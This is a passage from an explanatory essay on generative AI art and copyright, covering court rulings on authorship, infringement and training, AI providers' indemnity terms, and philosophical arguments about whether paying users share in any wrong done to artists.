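India's Copyright Office considered Thaler's picture in August 2026 and came closer than any American authority to accepting it. The Copyright Alliance reports that the Office found the picture original enough for a computer-generated work. The Office asked whether a legally recognised person had chosen the inputs and started a non-trivial process. It rejected the application only because Thaler had again named his machine as the author, so a claimant who named herself might have succeeded.

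Kenya's Copyright Tribunal is closer to the American position. It ruled in July 2026 that the author of an AI-generated work needs evidence of "sufficient human intervention", according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026).

### When somebody sues the user

An illustrator who sues the seller in the United States has to show that he owns a copyright, that her picture copies his drawing, and that it takes a substantial amount of what was original in the drawing, which courts call substantial similarity. Courts discount ideas, styles and the stock material of a genre, which anyone may use. The illustrator therefore can't claim the idea of a fox asleep in a boat, but the particular curl of this fox, with its torn ear and one paw over the side, may be his expression.

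Two works can share common tropes without one infringing the other's copyright, as in *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, a case that did not involve AI. Lynne Freeman claimed that the bestselling *Crave* novels infringed her unpublished paranormal romance. The court ruled against her without a trial because the similarities were tropes common to young adult romantic fantasy, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026). The federal appeals court for the western states may change its test for similarity. It scheduled a hearing for September 2026 on whether to keep the present version, which combines a comparison of specific features with an ordinary person's overall impression.

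The seller might say that she had never seen the illustrator's drawing. This would be a good defence if she had drawn the fox herself, since two people who independently draw the same fox do not infringe each other's copyright. It is weaker if the drawing was in the AI's training data, because the resemblance may come from there without her knowing. The Munich court in the OpenAI case rejected a defence of independent creation on these grounds, though the defendant was the provider, not a user.

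An American court can find that the seller infringed even if she acted in good faith and didn't know she was infringing. Her good faith mainly affects how much she owes. If the illustrator registered his drawing in time, he can ask for statutory damages, which normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The court may reduce the award to as little as $200 if the seller proves she had no reason to believe she was infringing. Fifty prints at $20 each bring in $1,000, so even a $750 award would take most of her revenue.

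Paying someone for the material doesn't change this. Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, bought thousands of research memos from a contractor to train its system. The contractor's writers had drawn on case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, and its owner, Thomson Reuters, sued Ross. In February 2025 the court found that the memos contained copies of 2,243 of the summaries and, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, quickly dismissed Ross's defense of innocent infringement. The ruling went to appeal on other questions.

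A licence from a reputable company may not be enough either. The photographer McGucken sued over jigsaw puzzles that showed five of his registered photographs. The packaging stated that the images were licensed from Shutterstock, a large picture agency. Copyhype's round-up of 13 November 2026 reports that most of his claims survived an attempt to have them dismissed. The court has not yet decided whether anyone infringed, and the makers may have had a valid licence. But a licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds, so someone who bought a picture in good faith remains answerable to the artist, though she may be able to recover her losses from the seller.

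### The Hachette book covers

A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette Book Group, claiming it had used AI to turn his copyrighted artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The artist may revise his claims and try again.

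The decision should reassure the print seller up to a point. The artist could not win simply by alleging that the publisher had fed his work to an AI system. He had to identify protected parts of his pictures in the finished covers, as he would if a human designer had made them. If an illustrator says that the model learned from his drawings but that the fox looks nothing like them, he has no claim of this kind against the seller. Whether he has a claim against the company that trained the model is a separate question.

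### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has directly considered whether the company or the user is liable for an output that repeats existing work. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and received all or part of them. Some answers mixed real lines with invented ones.

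OpenAI argued that users are responsible for an output because they produce it with their prompts, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument on 11 November 2025. The judges explained that OpenAI had chosen the training data, carried out the training and designed the models, while the prompts were simple and supplied none of the content, according to the full judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. The court held that OpenAI could not shift responsibility for the infringement to a user who wrote such open prompts.

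The court also set a low threshold for infringement. It found that four lines from the song "Männer", fifteen words in German, were original enough to be protected and were still recognisable despite the invented text around them. A user could easily overlook a passage that short in a long answer.

The ruling protects users less than it first appears to. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, notes that control can pass to a user who "provokes" the output. Someone who pastes in most of a song and asks for the missing lines would be closer to provoking the output than someone who asks what the chorus is. The case also concerned what happened inside the chat. A user who prints the lyrics on T-shirts and sells them makes new copies, and no user was before the court to argue about that. Meese adds that GEMA wants licence fees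 for what users do with outputs, including putting them online.

Good faith protects an infringer somewhat more in Germany than in the United States. A German court can order an innocent infringer to stop, but the rights holder can claim damages only from someone who acted intentionally or negligently. The standard of care is still strict. The Munich judges wrote that anyone using a protected work must check carefully and make certain that they have the right to do so. The case concerned OpenAI, which had known for years that its models could memorise text. A subscriber who had never heard of the song would have a better excuse, at least until she was told that the output copied it.

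OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that it was still open on 31 July 2026. That day GEMA also won most of its case against Suno in the lower court, though Suno can appeal. The court found that outputs repeating GEMA's songs infringed the right of reproduction.

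American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility for infringing outputs between AI providers and users. Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss a claim that the AI company Cohere had itself infringed publishers' copyrights through its outputs. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement that year. If judges extend that approach to AI companies, rights holders may have more reason to sue users.

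### How often ordinary prompts return existing work

GEMA named the songs it wanted, so its evidence shows that models can repeat lyrics but not how often they do so for users who don't request a particular song. Deliberate attempts to extract training data similarly exaggerate the risk for most subscribers, who aren't trying to do this. In 2021 research cited by the Munich judges, for example, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from one of OpenAI's early models.

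Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured the more ordinary case in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and looked for stretches of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. These stretches made up as much as 15 per cent of the text for some kinds of task. People's own writing on the same tasks overlapped far less. In the worst cases, the researchers found entire answers online. Asking the chatbot to be original reduced the overlap on average but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

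Fifty characters is about eight words, and many of the matches will be phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact me", which nobody owns, so the fifteen per cent figure is not a rate of infringement. The rare answer that repeats a whole page matters much more to a subscriber than the average, and she has no way of telling which answer that is.

The best-known figure for pictures comes from an older study, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), in which Somepalli, Singla and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and compared the results with part of that data. A little under 2 per cent of the pictures closely resembled a training image. Captions from the training data may prompt more copying than a request for a fox in a fishing boat would, but the researchers probably missed some matches because they searched only a fraction of the images. Both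 studies tested systems that companies have since replaced, so their results are a poor guide to the exact risk in late 2026.

### Who gets an indemnity

An indemnity would cover much of this risk, because the provider would pay if the illustrator sued. Several large providers offer one to business customers, but ordinary subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude don't get one. Microsoft announced its indemnity for paid commercial versions of Copilot in September 2023, and Google followed in October for some of its business products. In November, OpenAI extended cover to ChatGPT Enterprise and to developers who use its models through an API, which lets one program call another. Anthropic added an indemnity to its commercial terms from January 2024.

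The exclusions matter as much as the promise. In the terms that applied in 2025, OpenAI would not pay for a claim over an output if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- had switched off or ignored the filters, citations or other safety features;
- had changed the output, or combined it with something from another supplier;
- had no right to use the material she put in;
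- faced a trademark claim over her use of the output in trade.

Anthropic's exclusions were similar. Microsoft required customers to keep its filters on and not to try to generate infringing material, and Google excluded customers who infringed on purpose.

These exclusions can make it hard for a customer to have both copyright in an output and OpenAI's protection against infringement claims. A design studio that buys a generated fox through the API has no American copyright in it until somebody edits it creatively. Once somebody does, OpenAI can argue that the studio has lost its protection by changing the output. The trademark exclusion could also leave a merchandise seller unprotected if, for example, the fox turns out to resemble a company's mascot.

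This cover depends on the type of contract, not the amount paid. A one-person business that spends a few dollars through OpenAI's API can come under the indemnity, while a subscriber on OpenAI's most expensive individual plan has none and would have to pay for her own lawyer if the illustrator sued her.

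## Whether training without permission wrongs the people whose work was used

Even if the illustrator at the next table has no copyright claim against the seller, he may object that a company trained its model on his drawings. If the training did not wrong him, the source premise holds, because there is no wrong for the seller to share in.

Suppose an illustrator has a better case than most that training on his work wronged him. He has drawn animals in ink for twenty years, posts the drawings on his website and Instagram, and charges $300 for a commission. A company trained an image model on his drawings without asking him. A café owner who wants a fox for her menu gives the model a description followed by his name, and gets a picture that his regular customers take for his.

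Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, had much the same experience. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) recounts that users of Stable Diffusion got better fantasy scenes by adding Rutkowski's name to their prompts. Stability AI, which makes the system, disabled this only after he objected publicly. He and other artists say that fewer clients now want to hire them.

### Training in the courts

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Courts weigh several factors, chiefly whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

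In June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied the rule to Anthropic, which had trained its Claude models on books. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he held the training to be fair use, but not the building of a library of pirated books. On that reasoning, an author had a claim if Anthropic had downloaded the book from a pirate site but not if it had bought a copy, even if the model learned the same things either way.

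Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. The settlement compensates them for how Anthropic obtained the copies, not for the training, which Alsup had already found lawful.

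Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the authors who sued had argued the wrong points. He thought large numbers of competing machine-made books could defeat a fair use defence if authors proved the harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each decision dealt with the evidence in its own case, so neither settles later ones.

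The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the AI company, Ross Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had trained a legal search tool on memos derived from Westlaw's case summaries. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose. Some law firms had already switched from Westlaw to Ross.

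The illustrator's lawyer could cite that reasoning, since a service that draws his client's foxes on request also competes with his client. The company would answer that Ross's tool was not generative. It only returned passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, as the court pointed out. Lawyers still expect other litigants to try the reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

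In October 2026, authors and publishers suing OpenAI in New York were still arguing over whether the judge could decide fair use without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports them, told the court that a healthy market in training licences already exists. If that is right, a company that trains without a licence deprives rights holders of a fee they could have charged. The group also argued that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, which would combine the two questions that Alsup treated separately.

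*Getty Images v. Stability AI* did not settle whether training an AI model on copyrighted work without permission is lawful in the United Kingdom. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the country. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy. The High Court disagreed, since the model did not store Getty's photographs. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about models that had memorised song lyrics. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns against expecting a complete answer.

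A lawyer therefore couldn't tell the illustrator for certain whether the company broke the law. Even a clear ruling wouldn't settle whether the company treated him badly, because a company can act lawfully and still be unfair to the people it depends on.

### Theft of labour

Many artists call training theft. Goetze, a philosopher, agrees and argues that it is theft of their labour. One artist he quotes imagines robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. The bakers make the bread themselves, but they have no right to the wheat. Goetze rejects other things artists might mean by theft. Training does not take their originals from them. Generators sometimes reproduce a training image, but too rarely for that to be the main complaint. Copying a style can be wrong, but novices have always done it while learning.

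The argument draws on John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People own their labour.
2. An artist makes a drawing by applying labour to things anyone may use, such as ideas, techniques and works in the public domain.
3. The artist therefore owns the drawing.
4. Using what someone owns without permission is a kind of theft.
5. AI companies used artists' drawings without permission.

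The fourth step is the weakest. If every use without permission is theft, then the illustrator is a thief too, because he spent years studying other people's drawings of animals without asking them.

Goetze answers by appealing to the customs of sharing art. Artists who post their work expect other people to learn from it and generally welcome this. Until recently, most did not know that companies were collecting their work to train models. Goetze argues that no custom covered that use, so the companies needed to ask the artists for permission. Goetze compares the artists to people who post personal news on Facebook for their friends and never agreed to let the company use it to target advertisements.

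This reply is persuasive, though it relies more on what artists could expect than on Locke. But the lack of a custom allowing something doesn't show that it requires permission. Search engines copied artists' pictures into their indexes before any custom covered that, and most artists came to accept it, probably because a search engine sends people to the artist's website. The café owner, by contrast, never has to visit it. If so, the objection to training rests on the harm it does as well as on the lack of consent.

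Goetze also argues that generators harm artists. A human artist draws on a few works at a time and produces new ones slowly, while a generator draws on millions and can flood the market. Large technology companies gain, and artists who were already badly paid lose. He adds that royalties would not fix this. But a model trained only on works whose rights holders gave permission could put an illustrator out of business just as fast. The illustrator would still have a complaint, but it could not be that someone had taken his work.

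### Lost income, free-riding and control of a style

In a 2024 reply to the charge of theft, the philosopher Shoemaker separates three complaints that artists tend to make together and argues that none of them amounts to theft.

The illustrator has lost the café owner's $300 and may lose his livelihood. Shoemaker takes this seriously but compares it with what power looms did to weavers. Copyright was never meant to protect people from cheaper competition, and an illustrator has no better claim to such protection than a weaver.

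He can also complain of free-riding, since the company profits from a style he spent twenty years developing and has paid him nothing. Shoemaker answers by comparing copyrights with patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention. Patents are correspondingly hard to get, and American applicants succeeded only about 56 per cent of the time between 1996 and 2005. Copyright comes automatically with every doodle, but it mainly prevents copying. If every doodle carried a right as strong as a patent, artists would need licences from everyone who had influenced them. Most would probably pay the big media companies more than they earned from their own licences.

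The third complaint is about control, since strangers can now put the illustrator's foxes on posters for a political party he detests. For Shoemaker, this wrongs him only if somebody passes the posters off as his, which a skilled human forger could do without AI. The café owner may well wrong him in this way if she lets customers believe he drew her menu, but that is an objection to her deceiving customers, not to how the company trained the model.

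Shoemaker's replies on free-riding and style share the weak premise that no principled rule could forbid training AI on art while allowing people to learn from it. A harbour authority can ban trawlers and still allow anglers, although both catch fish, because trawlers can empty the bay. Shoemaker accepts that AI differs from human artists in something like this way, and likens it to an invasive plant crowding out native ones. But Shoemaker treats this as a reason to support artists directly, for example with public money, rather than to extend copyright.

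That is a sensible view of copyright, but it doesn't show that the company treated the illustrator fairly, because people can wrong each other in ways that have nothing to do with property.

### A right to keep crawlers out

McIntyre (2026) tried to find a rule that would restrict companies without restricting human learners. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, sets out McIntyre's two arguments and criticises them.

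McIntyre's argument against training without permission assumes that artists have a broad, patent-like right over the use of their work, though he ends up doubting that they do. The argument is that when a student learns from the illustrator's foxes, her freedom of thought outweighs that right, but a model has no freedom of thought to protect, so the right still holds against the company training it.

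He prefers an analogy with galleries, which can welcome visitors and still forbid cameras. Similarly, a website's owner can let people browse it while barring crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The owner claims control only over the technology people may use to copy the site, not over what they learn from it.

This fits the illustrator's own website well. If he had blocked crawlers and the company got round the block, it wronged him much as a visitor who smuggled a camera into the gallery would. Similarly, European Union law has since 2019 allowed companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, though how far this covers generative AI is disputed.

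The illustrator has less control over his Instagram account, because Meta owns the site. Bozenhard points out that Meta itself trains on public posts going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to refuse. McIntyre replies that artists can negotiate with the owners of the sites they use, which is the weakest premise in his argument. A few celebrities might manage it, but an illustrator with four thousand followers cannot bargain with Meta, and if he left Instagram he would lose the place where clients find him. Fans may also repost his drawings on sites that allow all crawlers.

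The gallery argument also gives little support to the claim that companies wronged artists whose work they collected before the artists knew there was anything to forbid. If a gallery has no sign about cameras, a visitor who takes a photograph has not obviously wronged it.

### Borrowers who can give reasons

If another illustrator began drawing his foxes, he could ask her why. She might credit him, explain what she was trying to do with the style, or be embarrassed and stop. Bozenhard calls what she owes him "inspirational responsibility". It has a moral side, which includes giving credit and respecting other artists' interests, and an artistic side, on which James Joyce deserves praise for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, while a writer of fan fiction may deserve criticism for adding nothing.

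Bozenhard argues that a model cannot bear this responsibility because it isn't a person and cannot justify what it does. Artists can trust one another and care about originality only if they can hold each other to account. He thinks this is a reason to restrict training but not human learning.

The difference is real, but it doesn't show that training wrongs the illustrator. People at the company chose the training data and decided not to ask him, and they can be asked for their reasons. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that responsibility would then be spread among too many people. But if forty employees helped make a bad decision, the illustrator can still complain to the company about all forty. Bozenhard also acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out what legal right would follow from his idea.

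None of the four philosophers shows that the company stole from the illustrator in the way a thief steals wheat, but the illustrator has a fair complaint. He shared his drawings under one set of expectations, and the company used them for something else, without asking, to make a product that takes commissions away from him. His complaint would be stronger if he had blocked crawlers or if the company had used pirated copies of his books. It would be weaker if nobody had ever asked for his style and he had posted his first drawing last month, knowing what AI companies do, though knowing about the practice would not mean he had agreed to it.

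### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often sum up what artists want as consent, credit and compensation. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people who do creative work for a living what they thought of these demands. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers; twelve had employers and eight freelanced. The researchers found them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a freelance hiring website, and their average age was under 29. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common each opinion is, but more useful for the reasons people gave.

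All 20 people wanted payment if a company trained a model on their work, and almost all wanted the company to ask first. They disagreed more about credit. Some wanted recognition, but others thought they were too little known for it to matter, or that credit belonged to their employer. Several did not want their names attached to a system whose output they could not control. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

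The illustrator might feel the same. In a sense he already gets credit, because the café owner has to type his name to get her fox, but that makes things worse for him by tying his name to pictures he never saw. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist who has sued Stability AI, had particular reason to worry about this. Goetze recounts that far-right trolls had altered her comics to carry racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that the words weren't hers. She later learned that image generators could imitate parts of her style.

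Payment doesn't amount to consent either. Authors in the Anthropic settlement are due about $3,000 a book, but the company used their work without asking them, and an author who would have refused at any price can't undo that. (The payment also doesn't depend on how much each book contributed to Claude, which is hard to measure.) Some people Kyi and colleagues interviewed cared much more about personal projects than about what they made at work. A product designer who was relaxed about his work for clients said he would be "mad" if somebody profited from the designs he really cared about.

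Consent can also mean very little. A software engineer said that his company could do what it liked with his code, so he and his colleagues couldn't really refuse. Another was comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but expected to be more reluctant once they threatened his job. If a company asked him only once, it might later rely on permission he would no longer give. Employees who agree to training may also get nothing extra for it. Many thought their salaries were enough while they worked there, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left.

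These differences matter when lawmakers choose a remedy. A levy on AI companies, or a compulsory licence that lets them use any work for a set fee, would pay artists without letting them refuse. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* instead proposes giving copyright holders a new right over AI training. But the artist may not hold the copyright. If the illustrator sold all his rights in a children's book, his publisher could decide whether a company may train on his drawings of foxes, and keep the fee.

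## Whether a paying user shares in the wrong

The print seller did not train the model. If a company wronged the illustrator by training on his drawings, it did so before she typed her request, and perhaps before she had heard of the service. But people sometimes share responsibility for wrongs that others commit, so the source premise could still be false. If the training did wrong him, her subscription might clear her of responsibility, make no difference or make her position worse.

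"I paid for this" would be a good answer to the illustrator if she had paid him. In fact she paid the company he is complaining about. He could be accusing her of any of these:

- **Contributing:** she helps the company commit the wrong, or commit it again.
- **Benefiting:** she has gained from something the company did at his expense, and she keeps the gain.
- **Rewarding:** she gives the company money for what the wrong produced.

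A person can contribute to a wrong, benefit from it or reward the wrongdoer without doing all three. A man who lends a burglar a ladder contributes, even if he gains nothing. A woman who inherits a stolen painting benefits without helping or paying the thief. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle from a thief who is about to give up stealing rewards him, but doesn't help him steal another.

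### Helping the company do it

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them is a wrongdoer. Someone who only pardons a wrong after it is over may be less than complicit, because she did nothing to bring it about.

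By this definition, the seller isn't complicit in training that ended before she subscribed. She may be complicit in training the next model, since her money helps pay for it. She could also supply data for it by uploading the illustrator's drawing and asking for something similar, if the provider trains on customers' inputs.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

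blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but bears no responsibility, so he bears no blame. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential her help was and how close it was to the wrong. Shared purpose is the extent to which she wants what the wrongdoer wants.

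Some invented scores show how this works for AI users. Suppose the seller subscribes freely, knowing how the company trains its model, so her responsibility is 1. The badness of the training is 0.5, and her contribution, as one customer among millions, is 0.000001. If she only wants a picture of a fox and doesn't care how the company makes it, her shared purpose is zero and her blame is 0.0000005. The café owner who types the illustrator's name to get his style without paying his fee shares some of the company's purpose. If her shared purpose is 0.2, her blame is about 0.2, or 400,000 times the seller's. Nobody can measure these factors so precisely, but when a company has millions of customers, a customer's purpose can matter far more than her share of its income.

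*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the philosopher's principle that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally participate in, "independently of the actual difference I make", and applies it to the airmen who bombed Dresden. One airman may have had no effect on how many people died, but something would be wrong with him if he didn't care what had happened for that reason.

Kutz's participants intend to do their part in something a group is doing, as the bomber crews did. Most subscribers only intend to buy a picture. A hobbyist who collects the illustrator's drawings, trains an add-on to imitate them and shares it with other users is much more like the bomber crews. But Kutz also considers ordinary customers, since his examples of how people become connected to wrongs include buying a table made of wood from a defoliated rain forest.

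### The stolen bicycle and the scholar's book

A woman buys a second-hand bicycle at a normal price, with a receipt and no reason to suspect it was stolen. A month later its owner recognises it. She has done nothing wrong, but either she or the owner has to bear a loss. Butt notes in *On Benefiting from Injustice* that in some places the law requires her to return the bicycle without compensation, while in others she may keep it.

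Goodin and Barry think in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* that innocent beneficiaries should normally give up what they gained once they discover the wrong. Beneficiaries should also take reasonable steps to find out whether there was one. Goodin and Barry imagine a man of fifty who learns that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He can't hand back an education, but he can pay the applicant who lost the place what it was worth to him. He may have an excuse for keeping some of the gain if it is inseparable from what he earned by his own efforts, or if repayment would cost him more than he gained.

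The philosopher Robert Fullinwider rejects duties of this kind for people who never asked for the benefit. In his example, an enemy of his neighbour switches the instructions left for a building firm, and the firm paves Fullinwider's driveway instead of the neighbour's. Fullinwider thinks paying the neighbour would be generous but not obligatory. Butt replies that Fullinwider could owe part of the cost. Suppose the neighbour paid £500 for the work, and Fullinwider would gladly have paid £200 for it. Paying £500 would leave him worse off than if nobody had touched his driveway, but paying £200 would not. Butt argues that people who condemn an injustice but refuse to give up what they gained from it undermine their own condemnation.

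The café owner is in a similar position. She would never have paid the illustrator's $300 fee. Suppose the fox on her menu is worth $60 to her and she spent $20 on a month's subscription. She is $40 better off, so by Butt's rule she owes the illustrator at most $40. Oddly, the $20 she paid the company reduces what she owes the person it wronged.

Butt, however, designed the limit for people who received a benefit involuntarily, whereas the café owner sought hers and could have avoided it by drawing her own fox. Even Fullinwider accepts that someone who knowingly and voluntarily benefits from a wrong may be less than innocent. Goodin and Pasternak go further in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, arguing that people can do wrong by intending, in certain ways, to benefit from a wrong, even if they couldn't have avoided the benefit.

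A subscriber may have signed up in good faith, like the woman with the bicycle. But if the subscriber has since read about the lawsuits and become convinced that the company wronged artists, renewing the plan is more like going back to the same man for a second bicycle.

Suppose a historian without access to a university library reads hundreds of articles on a pirate site and writes a book, which a reader buys for $30. Few people would say that the reader owes anything to those who wrote the articles, even if he knows how she did her research.

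Goodin and Barry give part of the explanation, since they don't count everything that follows from a wrong as a gain from it. If someone goes into a bar to escape the smoke of a deliberate plane crash, meets a future business partner there and makes a fortune, he need not give it up. The historian's book is more closely connected to the piracy, because she needed the articles. *Benefiting from Wrongdoing* (2014) offers a better test, on which an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm. The buyer who keeps the bicycle deprives its owner of it, but a reader who keeps the history book takes nothing from the articles' authors, and its footnotes may bring them readers.

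Generated pictures can resemble either case. The café menu uses a picture in the illustrator's style in place of one he could have sold. The seller's fox is closer to the history book because it looks like nothing the illustrator drew, though her prints compete with his at the next table, and a history book seldom competes with the articles its author read. The café owner therefore owes the illustrator something as a beneficiary, while the seller probably owes him very little.

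If the seller owes something, she may not know to whom. Goodin and Barry consider this problem too. If the man at Harvard knows only that one of 1,000 rejected applicants should have had his place, he must still give up the benefit. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a bribe, he might give up 30 per cent of it. Suppose the seller made $80 more than she would have with a model trained only on works whose rights holders agreed. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her provider wronged artists, she would give up $24. Dividing that among millions of source creators would be pointless, but she could give it to a fund for working artists.

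Butt, like Goodin and Barry, expects the wrongdoer to pay first. AI companies are still in business, and Anthropic has settled with authors, so users would at most owe what the companies leave unpaid. Nobody has paid the illustrator anything, so in his case that is everything he is owed.

### Free users, subscribers and licensed models

Suppose two people use the same image service, one with a free account and the other for $20 a month. They type the same request for a picture of a fox and get equally good results. The free user has gained slightly more because he paid nothing.

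The other two accusations are stronger against the subscriber than against the free user. He costs the company money to serve, while she gives it $20 every month, which rewards it for what it has done and helps it train again. So the payment she offers as a defence counts against her.

The difference between the neighbours may be small. The free user's activity may give the company data and raise the user numbers it shows investors. If a subscriber makes so many pictures that serving her costs $50 a month, the company loses $30 on her, at least for now. She can also cancel and explain why, and the company has more reason to notice that than the loss of a free user. But upgrading from the free plan can't have eased any worry she had about rewarding the company.

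A licensed model is trained only on works whose rights holders gave permission, so its subscribers are not accomplices to training without permission. Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, wonders how critics would feel about a model trained entirely on works in the public domain, or one that an artist trained only on her own works. Illustrators could still lose work to such a model, but that harm is separate from training without permission.

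Permission may not satisfy every artist either. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who resist generative AI, felt that asking for consent would make the technology "a lot more ethical". She still worried about what users would make with the models, as did some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed. A subscriber can respond to that worry by not making pictures that demean others.

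A company might also start paying creators whose works it used without permission, say $2 from each $20 subscription. The creators are then better off, and the subscriber, who benefits from their work, has less to make up for. But the company keeps the other $18, and the creators still haven't agreed to the use. Similarly, if a thief sells a bicycle and sends the owner a tenth of the price, the owner is slightly better off, but the buyer still doesn't legally own the bicycle. If the creators freely accept the arrangement, with a real option to refuse, later subscriptions support something they agreed to.

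### Whether one subscription makes a difference

The seller may reply that she contributes nothing, because the company would have trained its model without her and will train the next one whether or not she cancels. Philosophers have debated this kind of argument for decades, mostly by asking whether one person's decision to buy chicken affects how many chickens are raised.

In *Do I Make a Difference*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers an order for another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many people have bought before her has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that affects 25 chickens, so on average her purchase affects one. This average is the same for any crate size, because a larger crate makes her less likely to trigger an order but increases the effect proportionally if she does.

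The same sum works for cancellations. Suppose that with every 10,000th cancellation, the provider agrees to leave another 10,000 artists out of its next training run unless they consent. The seller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the cancellation that counts, and it would protect 10,000 artists. Her cancellation therefore protects one artist on average:

1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

Kagan adds that if exactly 30,000 people cancel, each of them can say that the third concession would not have happened without her, but if 34,000 cancel, none of them can. The seller doesn't know which group she will be in, so she should still go by the average effect of a cancellation.

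Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks this reasoning leaves out what people know about how businesses work. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A buyer makes a difference only as customer number 18,001, and the chance of that is far below 1 in 5,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, not one extra shirt. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack at every stage; supermarkets, for example, throw out some meat or sell it for dog food.

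Slack changes the sum for cancellations too. Suppose the provider normally loses between 4,000 and 6,000 subscribers a month and reconsiders its training only if it loses 10,000. The chance that the seller's cancellation is the 10,000th might then be 1 in 10 million. If it would still protect 10,000 artists, the sum becomes:

1/10,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.001

She now protects a thousandth of an artist on average, and even a slight inconvenience might seem to outweigh that.

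Norcross, who has made the same kind of argument as Kagan, maintains that such attacks fail. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Kagan's sum doesn't always work but think Budolfson exaggerates the slack. They cite an estimate that if Americans ate a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, an average of 0.76 for each chicken bought. Unless a shopper has reason to think her purchase is much less effective than the others, she should expect it to have roughly the average effect. They also examined an imaginary restaurant chain whose sales had stayed for ten years within the range that triggers no change. They calculated that even there, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches leads on average to more than 0.08 of an extra chicken, about a tenth of the usual figure.

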